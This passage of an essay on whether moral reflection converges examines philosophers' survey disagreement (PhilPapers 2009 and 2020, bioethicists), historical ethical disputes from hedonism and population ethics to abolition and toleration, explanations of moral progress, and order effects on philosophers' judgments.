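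The contrast between specific moral questions and general theory holds in some cases but is much weaker in others. Measured from the lowest possible level, agreement is 53% for abortion, 44% for the trolley problem and 38% for capital punishment, against 1% for normative ethics, 6% for moral principles and 8% for the five-way question. But agreement on the footbridge case is 20%, lower than on the theory of well-being.

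The biggest exception is eating animals. About as many respondents endorsed some restriction as accepted eating both meat and animal products, and the agreement rate is 40%. Part of that disagreement is between vegetarians and vegans. Counting them together, 54% of respondents who picked one answer thought eating meat was permissible and 46% thought it wasn't. This raises the agreement rate to 50%, but that is no better than coin-flipping would produce.

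This doesn't fit the idea that moral theories agree in familiar cases and disagree only in strange ones. Unlike pushing somebody off a footbridge, eating meat is a choice most people face several times a day, and philosophical journals have published arguments on both sides for decades. Philosophers are equally divided on environmental ethics, with 51% thinking that value in the natural world goes beyond human interests and 42% thinking that it doesn't. In politics, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, and the agreement rate on the exclusive shares is 55%, only a little above the floor.

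Philosophers may agree most where they started out alike. Respondents who believed in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible, and the correlation (−0.65) was among the strongest in the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were atheists and only 19% were theists. So the 76% agreement rate on abortion is due in large part to the profession's being mostly secular, and it would probably be much lower in a profession with as many believers as atheists. American philosophers were also more willing than others to accept capital punishment, and European philosophers less willing, but these correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.19).

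Reflection may have led most philosophers to atheism, and through atheism to their view of abortion. Their agreement would then be some evidence of convergence. But a survey taken at one time can't show which philosophers reasoned their way to a view and which already held it when they started graduate school.

Philosophers' theories affect what they think about particular cases, though not completely. The correlation between accepting consequentialism and being willing to push the man off the bridge was 0.42, which is high for this survey, but many consequentialists still wouldn't push. The order in which respondents saw the trolley and footbridge questions also changed some answers, particularly about the trolley. Bourget and Chalmers looked for a few underlying commitments that would explain philosophers' answers in general but didn't find them. The ten most informative answers together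 explained only about 12% of the variation in the rest.

The survey results seem to reflect many partly separate disputes, and people would have to settle each of them to reach the same endpoint. If nearly all moral disputes came instead from one or two basic disagreements, settling those would settle most of the others.

### Specialists

Most of the 1,785 respondents don't work on ethics, so the overall figures might reflect the casual opinions of logicians and philosophers of physics. If careful reflection on a subject makes people's views converge, specialists should agree with each other more than non-specialists do.

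Bourget and Chalmers compared the respondents who listed a field as a specialism with everyone else, leaving out "other" answers, and published the differences that were statistically significant. On some questions specialists did agree more:

- Among specialists in normative ethics, 88% would switch the trolley, against 82% of others. That raises the agreement rate from about 71% to 79%.
- They were also less willing to push the man off the bridge (24% against 29%), which raises the rate from about 58% to 63%.
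- They favoured general moral principles by 76% to 24%, while non-specialists were much closer to an even split. The rate goes from about 51% to 63%.
- Among specialists in applied ethics, 83% thought human genetic engineering permissible, against 76% of others, which raises the rate from about 63% to 72%.

These gains are between five and twelve points, which is less than one might expect if spending a career on a question tended to lead philosophers to its answer. On several central questions there was no significant difference. The published list has no entry for moral realism, abortion or capital punishment. Specialists in normative ethics were more likely than others to endorse deontology (49% against 37%), but these figures include philosophers who also endorsed another theory.

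Specialists in metaethics were more likely than others to be non-naturalists (39% against 29%) or expressivists (16% against 11%), and less likely to be constructivists (18% against 25%). Constructivism is in some ways a compromise between the other two views, since it allows for moral truths but makes them depend on human reasoning. So specialists seem less drawn to the compromise and more drawn to the views on either side of it, which does not look like convergence.

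Specialists in applied ethics lean the opposite way from other philosophers on eating meat, but they agree with one another about as little. Among the specialists, 41% thought it permissible to eat both meat and animal products, compared with 55% of other philosophers. If we again consider only whether eating meat is permissible, the agreement rate is about 52% among specialists and 51% among other philosophers.

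In an earlier survey, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) questioned 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight moral issues, including voting, organ donation and keeping in touch with one's mother. Here too, the ethicists held somewhat stricter views about eating meat, as well as about giving to charity. They did not behave significantly better than either comparison group on any issue. If that is right, ethicists could converge on the stricter view without being more motivated to act on it.

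It is unclear how much more likely ethicists are than other philosophers to object to eating meat. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier finding that 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively on a ten-point scale. In their own survey, 45% of all respondents and 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism. The two results may not conflict, since people can rate something as bad without calling it impermissible, and not all ethicists specialise in normative ethics, but in both surveys the specialists are far from unanimous.

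Even when specialists' views differ from their colleagues', expertise may not be the reason. The largest gap in the survey was over theism, which 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted, compared with 17% of other respondents. Presumably many of the specialists took up the subject because they were already religious. People who think eating meat is wrong might likewise be drawn to applied ethics. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell from their data whether specialising changes people's views or people's views lead them to specialise.

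### A survey of bioethicists

Bioethicists study the moral questions that arise in medicine and the life sciences, and some advise hospitals and governments. They are a useful comparison because much of their job is reaching practical verdicts. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert, Orszag and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States about abortion, medical aid in dying, the allocation of scarce resources and other issues, and about their normative commitments, religion, education and professional background.

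In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, Schonfeld (2024) interprets the results as showing that respondents had high levels of agreement and that their normative commitments were consistent with their views on particular issues. Schonfeld, then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, was largely unsurprised by the results.

High agreement is compatible with the other main finding, that bioethicists' normative commitments predict their views on bioethical issues. Suppose that 95% of consequentialists and 75% of deontologists accept some practice. Knowing someone's theory then helps to predict their verdict, even though large majorities of both groups accept the practice.

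But agreement among bioethicists is weak evidence about what people in general would come to think. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists differ from the American public in important ways. They may have reached their views by reflecting more, or they may have been unusual from the start. According to a summary of the study by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the field is less diverse than the US population and even than other academic disciplines. People with similar backgrounds who train together and sit on the same committees could agree for reasons largely unrelated to the strength of the arguments.

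### The choice of questions

An average over all the PhilPapers questions would be misleading, because the questions are not a random sample of moral questions. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that worked in multiple-choice form and would be familiar to at least half of the philosophers they invited. They found them by consulting editors and asking for suggestions on social media and philosophy blogs. Philosophers become familiar with a question mainly because it is disputed, and there would be little point in using one of 100 places for a question that everyone answers the same way.

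The survey didn't include questions about whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun or to own slaves. Philosophers would presumably agree almost unanimously that both are wrong. If the survey had contained a hundred such questions, the average agreement rate would have been far higher, but nobody would have learned much from the answers. The survey can show deep disagreement on contested questions, but not what proportion of moral questions are contested.

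The implications for convergence depend on which questions a ruler would face. If all the important decisions were like the one about torturing children, disputes over normative theory would hardly matter. But decisions about how to treat animals, or what sort of lives to create, look much more like the questions in the survey.

The surveys' fixed answers are another limitation. An essay in the magazine The Point objects that the format treats philosophy as choosing among given options, when much good philosophy consists of questioning those options. Its example is Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". Diamond is plainly troubled by the eating of animals, but her main point is that the usual arguments against it misunderstand what is at issue. If she and a utilitarian both chose vegetarianism, a survey would record them as agreeing. The essay also says that Iris Murdoch and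 Martha Nussbaum think ethics is more a matter of seeing a situation well than of deciding between options, which would make the trolley problem a poor test of anyone's moral views.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't support convergence. If some of the philosophers who chose the same answer disagree about what the question means, the reported agreement rates are too high. And if philosophers in the "other" group reject the question altogether, they disagree with the rest about something more basic than which answer is right.

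The survey covers almost no philosophy outside the Western tradition. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they couldn't find any that suited the format and that enough respondents would know. According to a planning document (PhilPapers 2020), the survey kept to English-language philosophy because there was no reliable information about philosophers who work in other languages, and because many of their traditions are so different that it wouldn't make sense to ask them these questions. When respondents named the dead philosophers they most identified with, 238 chose Aristotle and 188 chose Kant, while seven chose Confucius and six chose the Buddha.

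This gap probably makes philosophers look more alike than they are. Nearly all the respondents had read the same canon and learned to argue in the same style, yet they divided evenly among the three main families of theory. People trained in Confucian or Buddhist ethics might not recognise those three families as the right options. Including such people could produce more agreement, but that would be surprising.

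The survey also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, though the question was not about ethics in particular. 70% accepted or leaned towards yes and 19% no. Since most respondents were also moral realists, many of them presumably believe both that moral questions have correct answers and that reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree about those answers. Bourget and Chalmers write that philosophers' views could be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but that it is not clear that it does.

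## Ethical disputes that lasted and disputes that closed

The PhilPapers Survey shows how philosophers divided in 2020, but not whether they were closer together than the philosophers of 1820 or 320 BC. Three camps of equal size could be all that is left of thirty, or recent splits from a single camp. To find out which, one has to follow particular disputes through their main texts and check whether each new argument changed anyone's mind.

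Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether pleasure is the only good, whether we owe strangers as much as family, and whether one may break a duty to get a better outcome. Since the 1980s they have also argued intensely about how to value the number of future people. By contrast, hardly any philosopher now defends slavery, religious persecution or the legal subjection of women, all of which respectable people defended for centuries.

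### Is pleasure the only good?

Eudoxus, a mathematician who worked alongside Plato, argued that pleasure is the good because every animal pursues it. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who defends pleasure, to imagine a life of the greatest pleasures but without memory, knowledge or true belief. Protarchus would not remember having enjoyed himself, or even know that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates calls this the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer. Protarchus also agrees that nobody would choose a life of pure thought without pleasure, so the best life must combine the two.

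Aristotle added that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed the things children enjoy. He thought the value of a pleasure depends on the value of the activity it belongs to. A generation later Epicurus again made pleasure the goal of life, but he meant freedom from pain and anxiety rather than feasting. By that definition, a quiet life among friends is about as pleasant as a life can be, and the objection that hedonism suits cattle is much weaker.

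Jeremy Bentham revived the view in 1789 and proposed measuring pleasures by their intensity and duration, among other things. He thought that push-pin, a children's game, was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. John Stuart Mill, whom Bentham helped educate, disagreed in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that some pleasures are better in kind, because people who know both sorts prefer the ones that use their higher faculties.

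Henry Sidgwick objected that Mill had abandoned hedonism. If an experienced judge prefers a smaller pleasure from poetry to a larger one from push-pin, something about poetry other than its pleasantness must explain the preference. Sidgwick therefore went back to counting only the quantity of pleasure. G. E. Moore accepted the objection in 1903 but concluded that hedonism was false.

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is now the best-known argument against hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. His argument has the same structure as the one in Plato's *Philebus*, written more than two thousand years earlier. Both philosophers describe a life that has all the pleasure anyone could want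 but lacks something else, and ask who would choose it.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. So some of people's reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life they already have.

Hedonism has lost ground, but about an eighth of philosophers in the 2020 survey still supported it. Its critics have split into desire theorists and objective list theorists, who disagree with each other about as deeply as they do with hedonists.

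### Do we owe strangers what we owe family?

In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care for other people's families and states as they do for their own, because robbery and war come from caring only for one's own. His followers, the Mohists, asked sceptics to imagine a man leaving for a war he may not survive, who has to entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One friend cares for everybody's family as his own, and the other doesn't. The Mohists said that even people who reject impartial care would choose the impartial friend.

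Confucians thought that concern should start at home and grow weaker as it extends outwards, while Mohists defended impartial care. In the fourth century BC, the Confucian Mencius objected that impartial care amounts to having no father, and he asked whether a Mohist really believed that people love a neighbour's baby as they love their brother's. We want other people to be impartial towards our families, but a Confucian could want this and still put his own family first.

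The Mohist school died out after the unification of China in 221 BC, while the Confucians gained the support of the Han emperors. State patronage probably had at least as much to do with this as the quality of the arguments.

William Godwin argued for the impartial side in England in 1793. He said that if a great archbishop and his chambermaid were trapped in a fire and you could save only one, you should save the archbishop, who will do more good, even if the chambermaid is your mother. By 1799 he had married Mary Wollstonecraft, she had died, and he gave family affection a much larger place in his ethics. Experience seems to have changed his view at least as much as his critics did.

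In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick found it self-evident that a person should aim at their own greatest happiness, and equally self-evident that nobody's happiness matters more than anyone else's. Unless God makes the two principles coincide, they will sometimes conflict, and Sidgwick could find no reason to prefer either. He called this the dualism of practical reason. It is a difficult case for anyone who expects reflection to settle ethical questions, because an exceptionally careful philosopher could not settle this one even for himself.

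Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer argues that you ought to wade in even if it ruins your clothes, because we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. He then argues that distance makes no difference, so we ought to give to famine relief until giving more would mean giving up something of comparable importance. Some readers have acted on this, and since 2009 the organisation Giving What We Can has asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Mencius had used nearly the same case, a child about to fall into a well, to show that everyone has the beginnings of compassion. He thought this compassion should grow outwards from the family, whereas Singer thinks it shouldn't weaken with distance.

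Bernard Williams replied to the impartialists in 1976 with the example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many". Consequentialists took the point seriously, and Peter Railton answered in 1984 that a good consequentialist may form attachments so strong that he won't always do what is best, because people with such attachments do more good over a lifetime.

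Both sides now agree that parents should love their own children more than they love strangers. They disagree about why, and about how much a well-off parent may spend on a child while strangers starve.

### May one break a duty for a better outcome?

The example of the murderer at the door comes from an exchange in 1797. Benjamin Constant, a French-Swiss writer, argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and a murderer has none. Kant replied that truthfulness is a duty to humanity in general, because lies undermine the trust that every contract depends on. He also held that a liar is responsible for whatever follows. In his example, you tell the murderer that your friend is out, not knowing that he really has slipped out. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought you could justly be blamed for the death.

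Very few people have followed Kant here. Even Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, in 1986, have looked for a way to permit the lie. Mill agreed that the rule against lying is close to sacred but said that all moralists allow exceptions, above all to protect someone from harm. He wanted people to follow ordinary rules in daily life and consult utility when the rules conflict.

W. D. Ross took a position in between in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would give him 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would give someone else 1,001. Ross thought it would be wrong to break the promise for one extra unit, though a big enough difference could justify it. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, not harming others and doing good, but offered no formula for weighing them. The dispute then became partly about how to weigh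 these duties, and two followers of Ross can disagree about that indefinitely.

In 1967 Philippa Foot compared a judge who frames an innocent person to appease rioters with the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people towards one. She thought the driver may steer towards the one because he will kill somebody whatever he does. The judge can avoid killing anyone, and she thought he must do so because the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help.

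Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's explanation he should leave the switch alone, yet most people think he may turn it. Thomson also invented the footbridge case, and philosophers spent decades looking for a principle that would permit turning the trolley but forbid the push. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley, since he would be imposing a sacrifice on somebody else that he would not make himself. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey would still switch.

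The extreme positions have lost most of their support, and Parfit claimed that the best versions of the rival theories converge. But each new explanation of our ordinary moral judgments has prompted a counterexample, so philosophers now have more positions to choose from than Kant and Constant did.

### How many people should there be?

Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that the greatest total happiness might require a larger population with a lower average. Parfit developed this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On a scale where 100 is the welfare of an excellent life and 0 is that of a life no better for the person than not existing, ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Eleven trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have 1.1 trillion. If a larger total is better, the second population is better.

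Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, that would be better if other things are equal. According to *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision*, this is a problem for utilitarianism and for any other theory on which welfare counts at least when nothing else is at stake, because the comparison holds other things equal.

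Ranking populations by average welfare instead can imply that adding people in torment is better than adding people with very good lives. Suppose ten billion people live at a welfare level of 100. Adding a million people in torment at −100 lowers the average to about 99.98, while adding a billion people with very good lives at 90 lowers it to about 99.1. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of implication the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

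Parfit hoped that somebody would find a "Theory X" without such results. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved that nobody could find quite what Parfit wanted. As Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, summarise the proof, any plausible ranking of populations must imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of two conditions. *Mere Addition* holds that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. *Non-Antiegalitarianism* holds that, of two populations of the same size, one with a higher total shared equally is better than one with a lower total shared unequally. Three worlds are enough to show the conflict:

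| World | People and welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, and 20 trillion at 0.05 | 2 trillion |
| Z | 20.01 trillion at 0.1 | 2.001 trillion |

A+ is A with extra people whose lives are worth living, so by Mere Addition it is at least as good as A. Z has the same number of people as A+, a higher total and perfect equality, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism it is better than A+. Z is therefore better than A.

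To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, one has to reject Mere Addition, reject Non-Antiegalitarianism, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius later proved similar theorems from weaker premises, which are harder to deny. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears write in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* (2020) that such theorems appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.

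A theorem like this settles that no theory can satisfy every condition, but it leaves open which condition to drop. Two people could start with the same beliefs, make no mistakes, and restore consistency by giving up different ones, so reflective equilibrium could lead them to different views.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Ng and MacAskill, agree that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that the clash between plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of theories matter and may be decisive. They don't say whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

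They also disagree about why their shared claims are right. Some distrust the intuition because people can't picture such large numbers and may imagine themselves among the better-off few. Some read the theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think the conclusion has no consequences for real decisions, or that "a life worth living" is too unclear to use in ranking worlds.

Some also argue that the average view has its own repugnant results. Suppose a hundred trillion people already exist at welfare level −1. Adding ten billion excellent lives would barely change the average, while adding ten quadrillion lives at 0.1 would bring it above zero. The average view therefore favours adding the enormous population of barely worthwhile lives.

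Parfit himself came to agree about the method. Zuber and colleagues quote a late paper in which he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". Their statement is modest progress, since its signatories agreed on what should count as an objection, which people with opposed theories can do. But the signatories chose to sign, so their number is little evidence of what others in the field think.

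### Three disputes that closed

People had arguments against slavery long before anyone abolished it. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reported that some of his contemporaries thought it contrary to nature. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, thinks nearly every moral tradition has recognised something wrong with slavery, but that people found ways to justify it anyway. One justification was that slaves were captives whose lives had been spared in a just war. Mid-eighteenth-century critics made this argument look ridiculous, which Brown counts as a real intellectual change.

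In the 1770s American patriots blamed British slave merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Brown takes the quarrel as evidence that both sides knew slavery was wrong, but very little changed in the short term because they had not converged on the motivation to act. He credits that later motivation to the Quakers, who had no fixed creed and so left more room for dissenters, and to the American Revolution, which turned slavery into a political issue.

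Economic interest doesn't explain abolition in any simple way. According to The New York Review of Books, slavery in the Americas was very profitable, and the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 an "econocide". Economic change may still have helped. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants to argue that campaigners succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Both claims can be true, because wage labour could work well enough to make slavery look dispensable and still be less profitable.

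Moral argument alone did little to persuade people who benefited from slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) finds that appeals to the Golden Rule had little effect on the biases of white Americans. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture in which she discusses John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He came to look back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

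Abolition then spread through coercion. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, abolishing the slave trade was an eccentric idea until the 1780s, and after 1807 other European empires had to be "cajoled or coerced" into it. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force seems too strong. Vermont outlawed slavery in 1777, a decade before the London campaign began. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves in a revolt that started in 1791, though a revolt is no better evidence than coercion for the power of argument.

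Reflection has sometimes led people to the wrong view of religious persecution. Augustine at first opposed using force against dissenting Christians, but he changed his mind after people who had conformed out of fear of imperial laws became, he thought, sincere Catholics. In 1689 John Locke argued that force can't produce belief. Jonas Proast replied, much as Augustine had argued, that force can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Philosophers still disagree about whether Locke had a good answer.

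Religious toleration eventually prevailed. More than a century of religious wars had shown rulers the harm of trying to impose one faith, and merchants had reasons to trade with people of other faiths. England's Toleration Act of 1689 covered Protestant dissenters but not Catholics or people who denied the Trinity, and Parliament extended rights to other groups over the next two centuries. The Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom in 1965. Some governments still punish people for leaving their religion, so the dispute is more settled among philosophers than in law.

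Plato proposed in the *Republic* that women could rule, and Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's education and rights in 1792. In 1867 Mill asked Parliament to give women the vote and lost by 196 votes to 73. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he argued that nobody could know what women were naturally suited to, because everyone had seen them only in subjection, and that the way to find out was to remove the restrictions.

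Removing the restrictions took organised movements, and women's wage work probably helped. Switzerland shows how little the timing can depend on new arguments. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a 1959 referendum and accepted them in 1971. The arguments had hardly changed, but by 1971 Switzerland was an embarrassing exception in Europe. In 1990 a federal court imposed women's suffrage on the last canton that refused it.

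Social movements, like arguments, can contribute to moral reflection. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* describes progressive social movements as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. Campaigners against the slave trade worked hard to make people look at what they already knew about it, which is one thing reflection is supposed to do.

### Explanations of moral progress

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks these changes are evidence that people discover moral truths. War, torture, slavery, racism and the status of women are separate issues, yet for centuries opinion on all of them has moved towards equality, individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence in most of the world. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes like the end of legal segregation in the United States in the 1960s. Liberal values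 also go against the bias towards one's own group that evolution and culture would lead us to expect.

Huemer's explanation requires only that, at any time, a few people have slightly more accurate moral views than their neighbours. Locke saw that persecuting other believers was wrong but still refused to tolerate atheists, and once people had accepted his position it was easier to extend toleration further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are on average less biased than their opponents, and because thoughtful people tend to have influential jobs. On this account, slavery ended because it was unjust and people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate.

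Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, give three other explanations for the same trend:

- There was one big wave of liberal values, and history could easily have produced a different one. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War they might be more authoritarian.
- Liberal values suit industrial and post-industrial societies, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. Values might then change again when the economy does, for example if human labour lost its economic value.
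- Globalisation rewards conformity, because countries with similar values find it easier to trade and avoid war.

None of the three gives any reason to expect further progress. They add that people today will naturally think values have improved, since they judge by today's values.

Whether a change counts as moral progress or regress can also depend on the theory used to judge it. A total utilitarian might count the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. The dispute about population ethics that would decide the question is unsettled.

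The abolition of slavery is the best evidence for the contingent-wave explanation. According to a summary of Brown's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once in history, whereas an inevitable change should have had several independent beginnings. Huemer could reply that moral knowledge builds up slowly and that later campaigns were unnecessary after one had succeeded. Still, if the injustice of slavery was leading people towards abolition, thousands of years is a long time to go without a lasting campaign.

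The strength of Huemer's trend as evidence also depends on whether the changes in it happened independently. He gives abolition dates for 49 countries. If each country decided separately, they are 49 pieces of evidence, but if most were following or obeying Britain, there are far fewer. Hopster makes the same point about the whole trend. Feminists and abolitionists borrowed each other's language of rights, independence movements copied one another, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 in response to a war they had all just been through.

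Other critics of Huemer attribute moral progress to different causes. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, appeals to self-interest, which he thinks doesn't track moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, finds a gap in that argument. The gap may be that self-interest can track morality. If moral rules are partly terms that it is rational for everyone to accept, people pursuing their long-run interests could arrive at them. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, explains progress by the institutions that store moral improvements and pass them on, and denies that realism can account for it.

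Hopster still gives reflection a role, because he thinks campaigners often won by exposing inconsistencies. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of the judgments. Hopster concedes that people can restore consistency by caring about fewer beings or about more, so the demand for consistency doesn't determine the direction of change. Ng's theorem doesn't determine it either. In the historical cases, shared experiences such as the world wars helped determine the direction.

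Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging such changes by how they came about, which avoids assuming that today's values are right. If people changed their norms because they had reduced a bias, or had tried living by different rules and learned from it, that is some reason to call the change progress. Abolition partly meets this test. Countries that abolished slavery under British military pressure did not meet it at the time, though they may have learned something afterwards.

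If Huemer is right, history gives some support to the idea that reflection converges accurately. But his mechanism needs reformers, opponents and several generations, each starting where the last one stopped. A person thinking alone, however long, would not have critics like those who told Locke's successors that he had stopped too soon.

### Do disputes shrink, move or multiply?

The long disputes have changed in three ways. Extreme views have lost support. Few philosophers now agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is, or with the young Godwin that one should save a great benefactor of humanity from a fire before one's own mother. The disputes have also moved from general questions to narrower ones, such as how much a promise weighs or why one may turn a trolley toward one person to save five but not push a man in front of it. And the number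 of serious positions has grown, fastest in population ethics, where each new impossibility theorem presents a set of plausible principles that can't all be true, and philosophers can differ over which to reject. The 2020 survey counts the supporters of each position it lists but doesn't show how many of those positions are recent.

The disputes over slavery, persecution and the subjection of women ended in agreement, but the disagreement between moral theories remained. Utilitarians, Kantians and evangelical Christians all came to condemn slavery, and none had to concede that another group was right about the foundations of ethics. This is what we would expect if people converge on questions where several theories already support the same conclusion and the main obstacle is some powerful interest.

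The victims could also fight back. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that oppressed groups won much of this progress through protest, strikes and persuasion, while the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't organise. People who don't exist yet can't organise either. Two of the questions that still divide philosophers most, how to treat animals and how many people there should be, are about beings who can't fight back.

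In hindsight, disputes can also seem to have closed for better reasons than they did. According to a New York Review of Books review of Kwame Anthony Appiah's book on honour, changes in social class and public opinion gave new force to old arguments against duelling. Arguments can lose support in the same way. A scholar in China in 100 AD could have concluded that reflection had settled the question of impartial concern for strangers, since the Mohists, who had argued for it, were gone and hardly anyone took their side.

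## What moves philosophers' moral judgments

The argument against convergence assumes that moral philosophers disagree even though they have reflected well. Better reflection might remove much of their disagreement if it comes from things a careful thinker would ignore, such as which of two cases they heard first, but might not if it comes from lasting differences in temperament.

### Philosophers who answered twice

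Some philosophers took both the first PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and the second in 2020, so one can compare their answers. Bourget and Chalmers report only percentages for this group, but the percentages are consistent with a total of 337 people.

*Swing* is the change in an answer's relative strength between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Relative strength is the share of respondents who chose only that answer minus the average share across the listed answers. In 2009, for example, 29.4% chose consequentialism and the average for the three normative theories was 22.7%, so consequentialism had a relative strength of about 6.7 points. In 2020 it had 23.7% against an average of 21.1%, or about 2.6 points, so the swing was about four points away from consequentialism. Using relative strength helps because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers, which tended to lower the share choosing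 only one. If every share had fallen by the same amount, every swing would be zero.

The table gives the percentages for the same people in both years. "Other" includes those who endorsed several answers or skipped the question.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 | −4.0 |
| | deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 | −0.4 |
| | virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 | +4.4 |
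| | other | 31.8 | 36.8 | |
| Trolley problem | switch | 74.8 | 67.4 | −5.9 |
| | don't switch | 6.2 | 10.7 | +5.9 |
| | other | 19.0 | 21.9 | |
| Metaethics | moral realism | 54.9 | 56.4 | +2.2 |
| | anti-realism | 30.6 | 27.6 | −2.2 |
| | other | 14.5 | 16.0 | |

Most of the 30 questions had swings under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers think supports the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. But four of the five questions on ethics had a swing above two points, and the trolley problem had the largest swing in the survey.

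These changes of view did not bring the group closer to agreement. Its agreement rate on normative ethics fell from 35% to 34%, because consequentialism's lead shrank and left the three camps closer in size. On the trolley problem the rate fell from 86% to 76%, and on moral realism it rose from 54% to 56%.

Swings are net figures, so if ten Kantians became utilitarians and ten utilitarians became Kantians, the swing would be zero. The survey therefore can't settle Leiter's claim that lifelong Kantians never convert to utilitarianism, or utilitarians to Kantianism. It does show that at least about a fifth of those who chose only consequentialism in 2009 gave some other answer in 2020. But deontology lost support too, and most of the net movement was into "other". Some of those who switched may have come to doubt that any single theory is entirely right, and others may have used the new form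 to express a mixed view they already held.

Philosophers' views may have changed so little because they had weighed the main arguments long before 2009 and had no reason to revise their conclusions. Or they may have become entrenched, and resist good objections to views they have taught and published for years. If philosophers on both sides settled their views by weighing the same arguments well, more of the same reflection probably won't bring them together. If they are entrenched, they have partly stopped reflecting, and their disagreement is weaker evidence of what further reflection would do.

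### Order effects

We can test how settled a judgment is by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the judgment changes too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, and others were about whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely, or whether snatching a life preserver from a drowning person is worse than failing to offer your own. The order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that even the 91 respondents with a philosophy PhD and a competence or specialism in ethics were no less affected by the order.

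The order of presentation affected some judgments more than others. Schwitzgebel (2012) explains that people who see the switch case first tend to approve of turning the trolley. They then condemn pushing the man off the footbridge rather than concluding that it must be fine too. People who see the footbridge case first also condemn the push, but many of them then judge turning the trolley more harshly, presumably because it resembles what they have just condemned.

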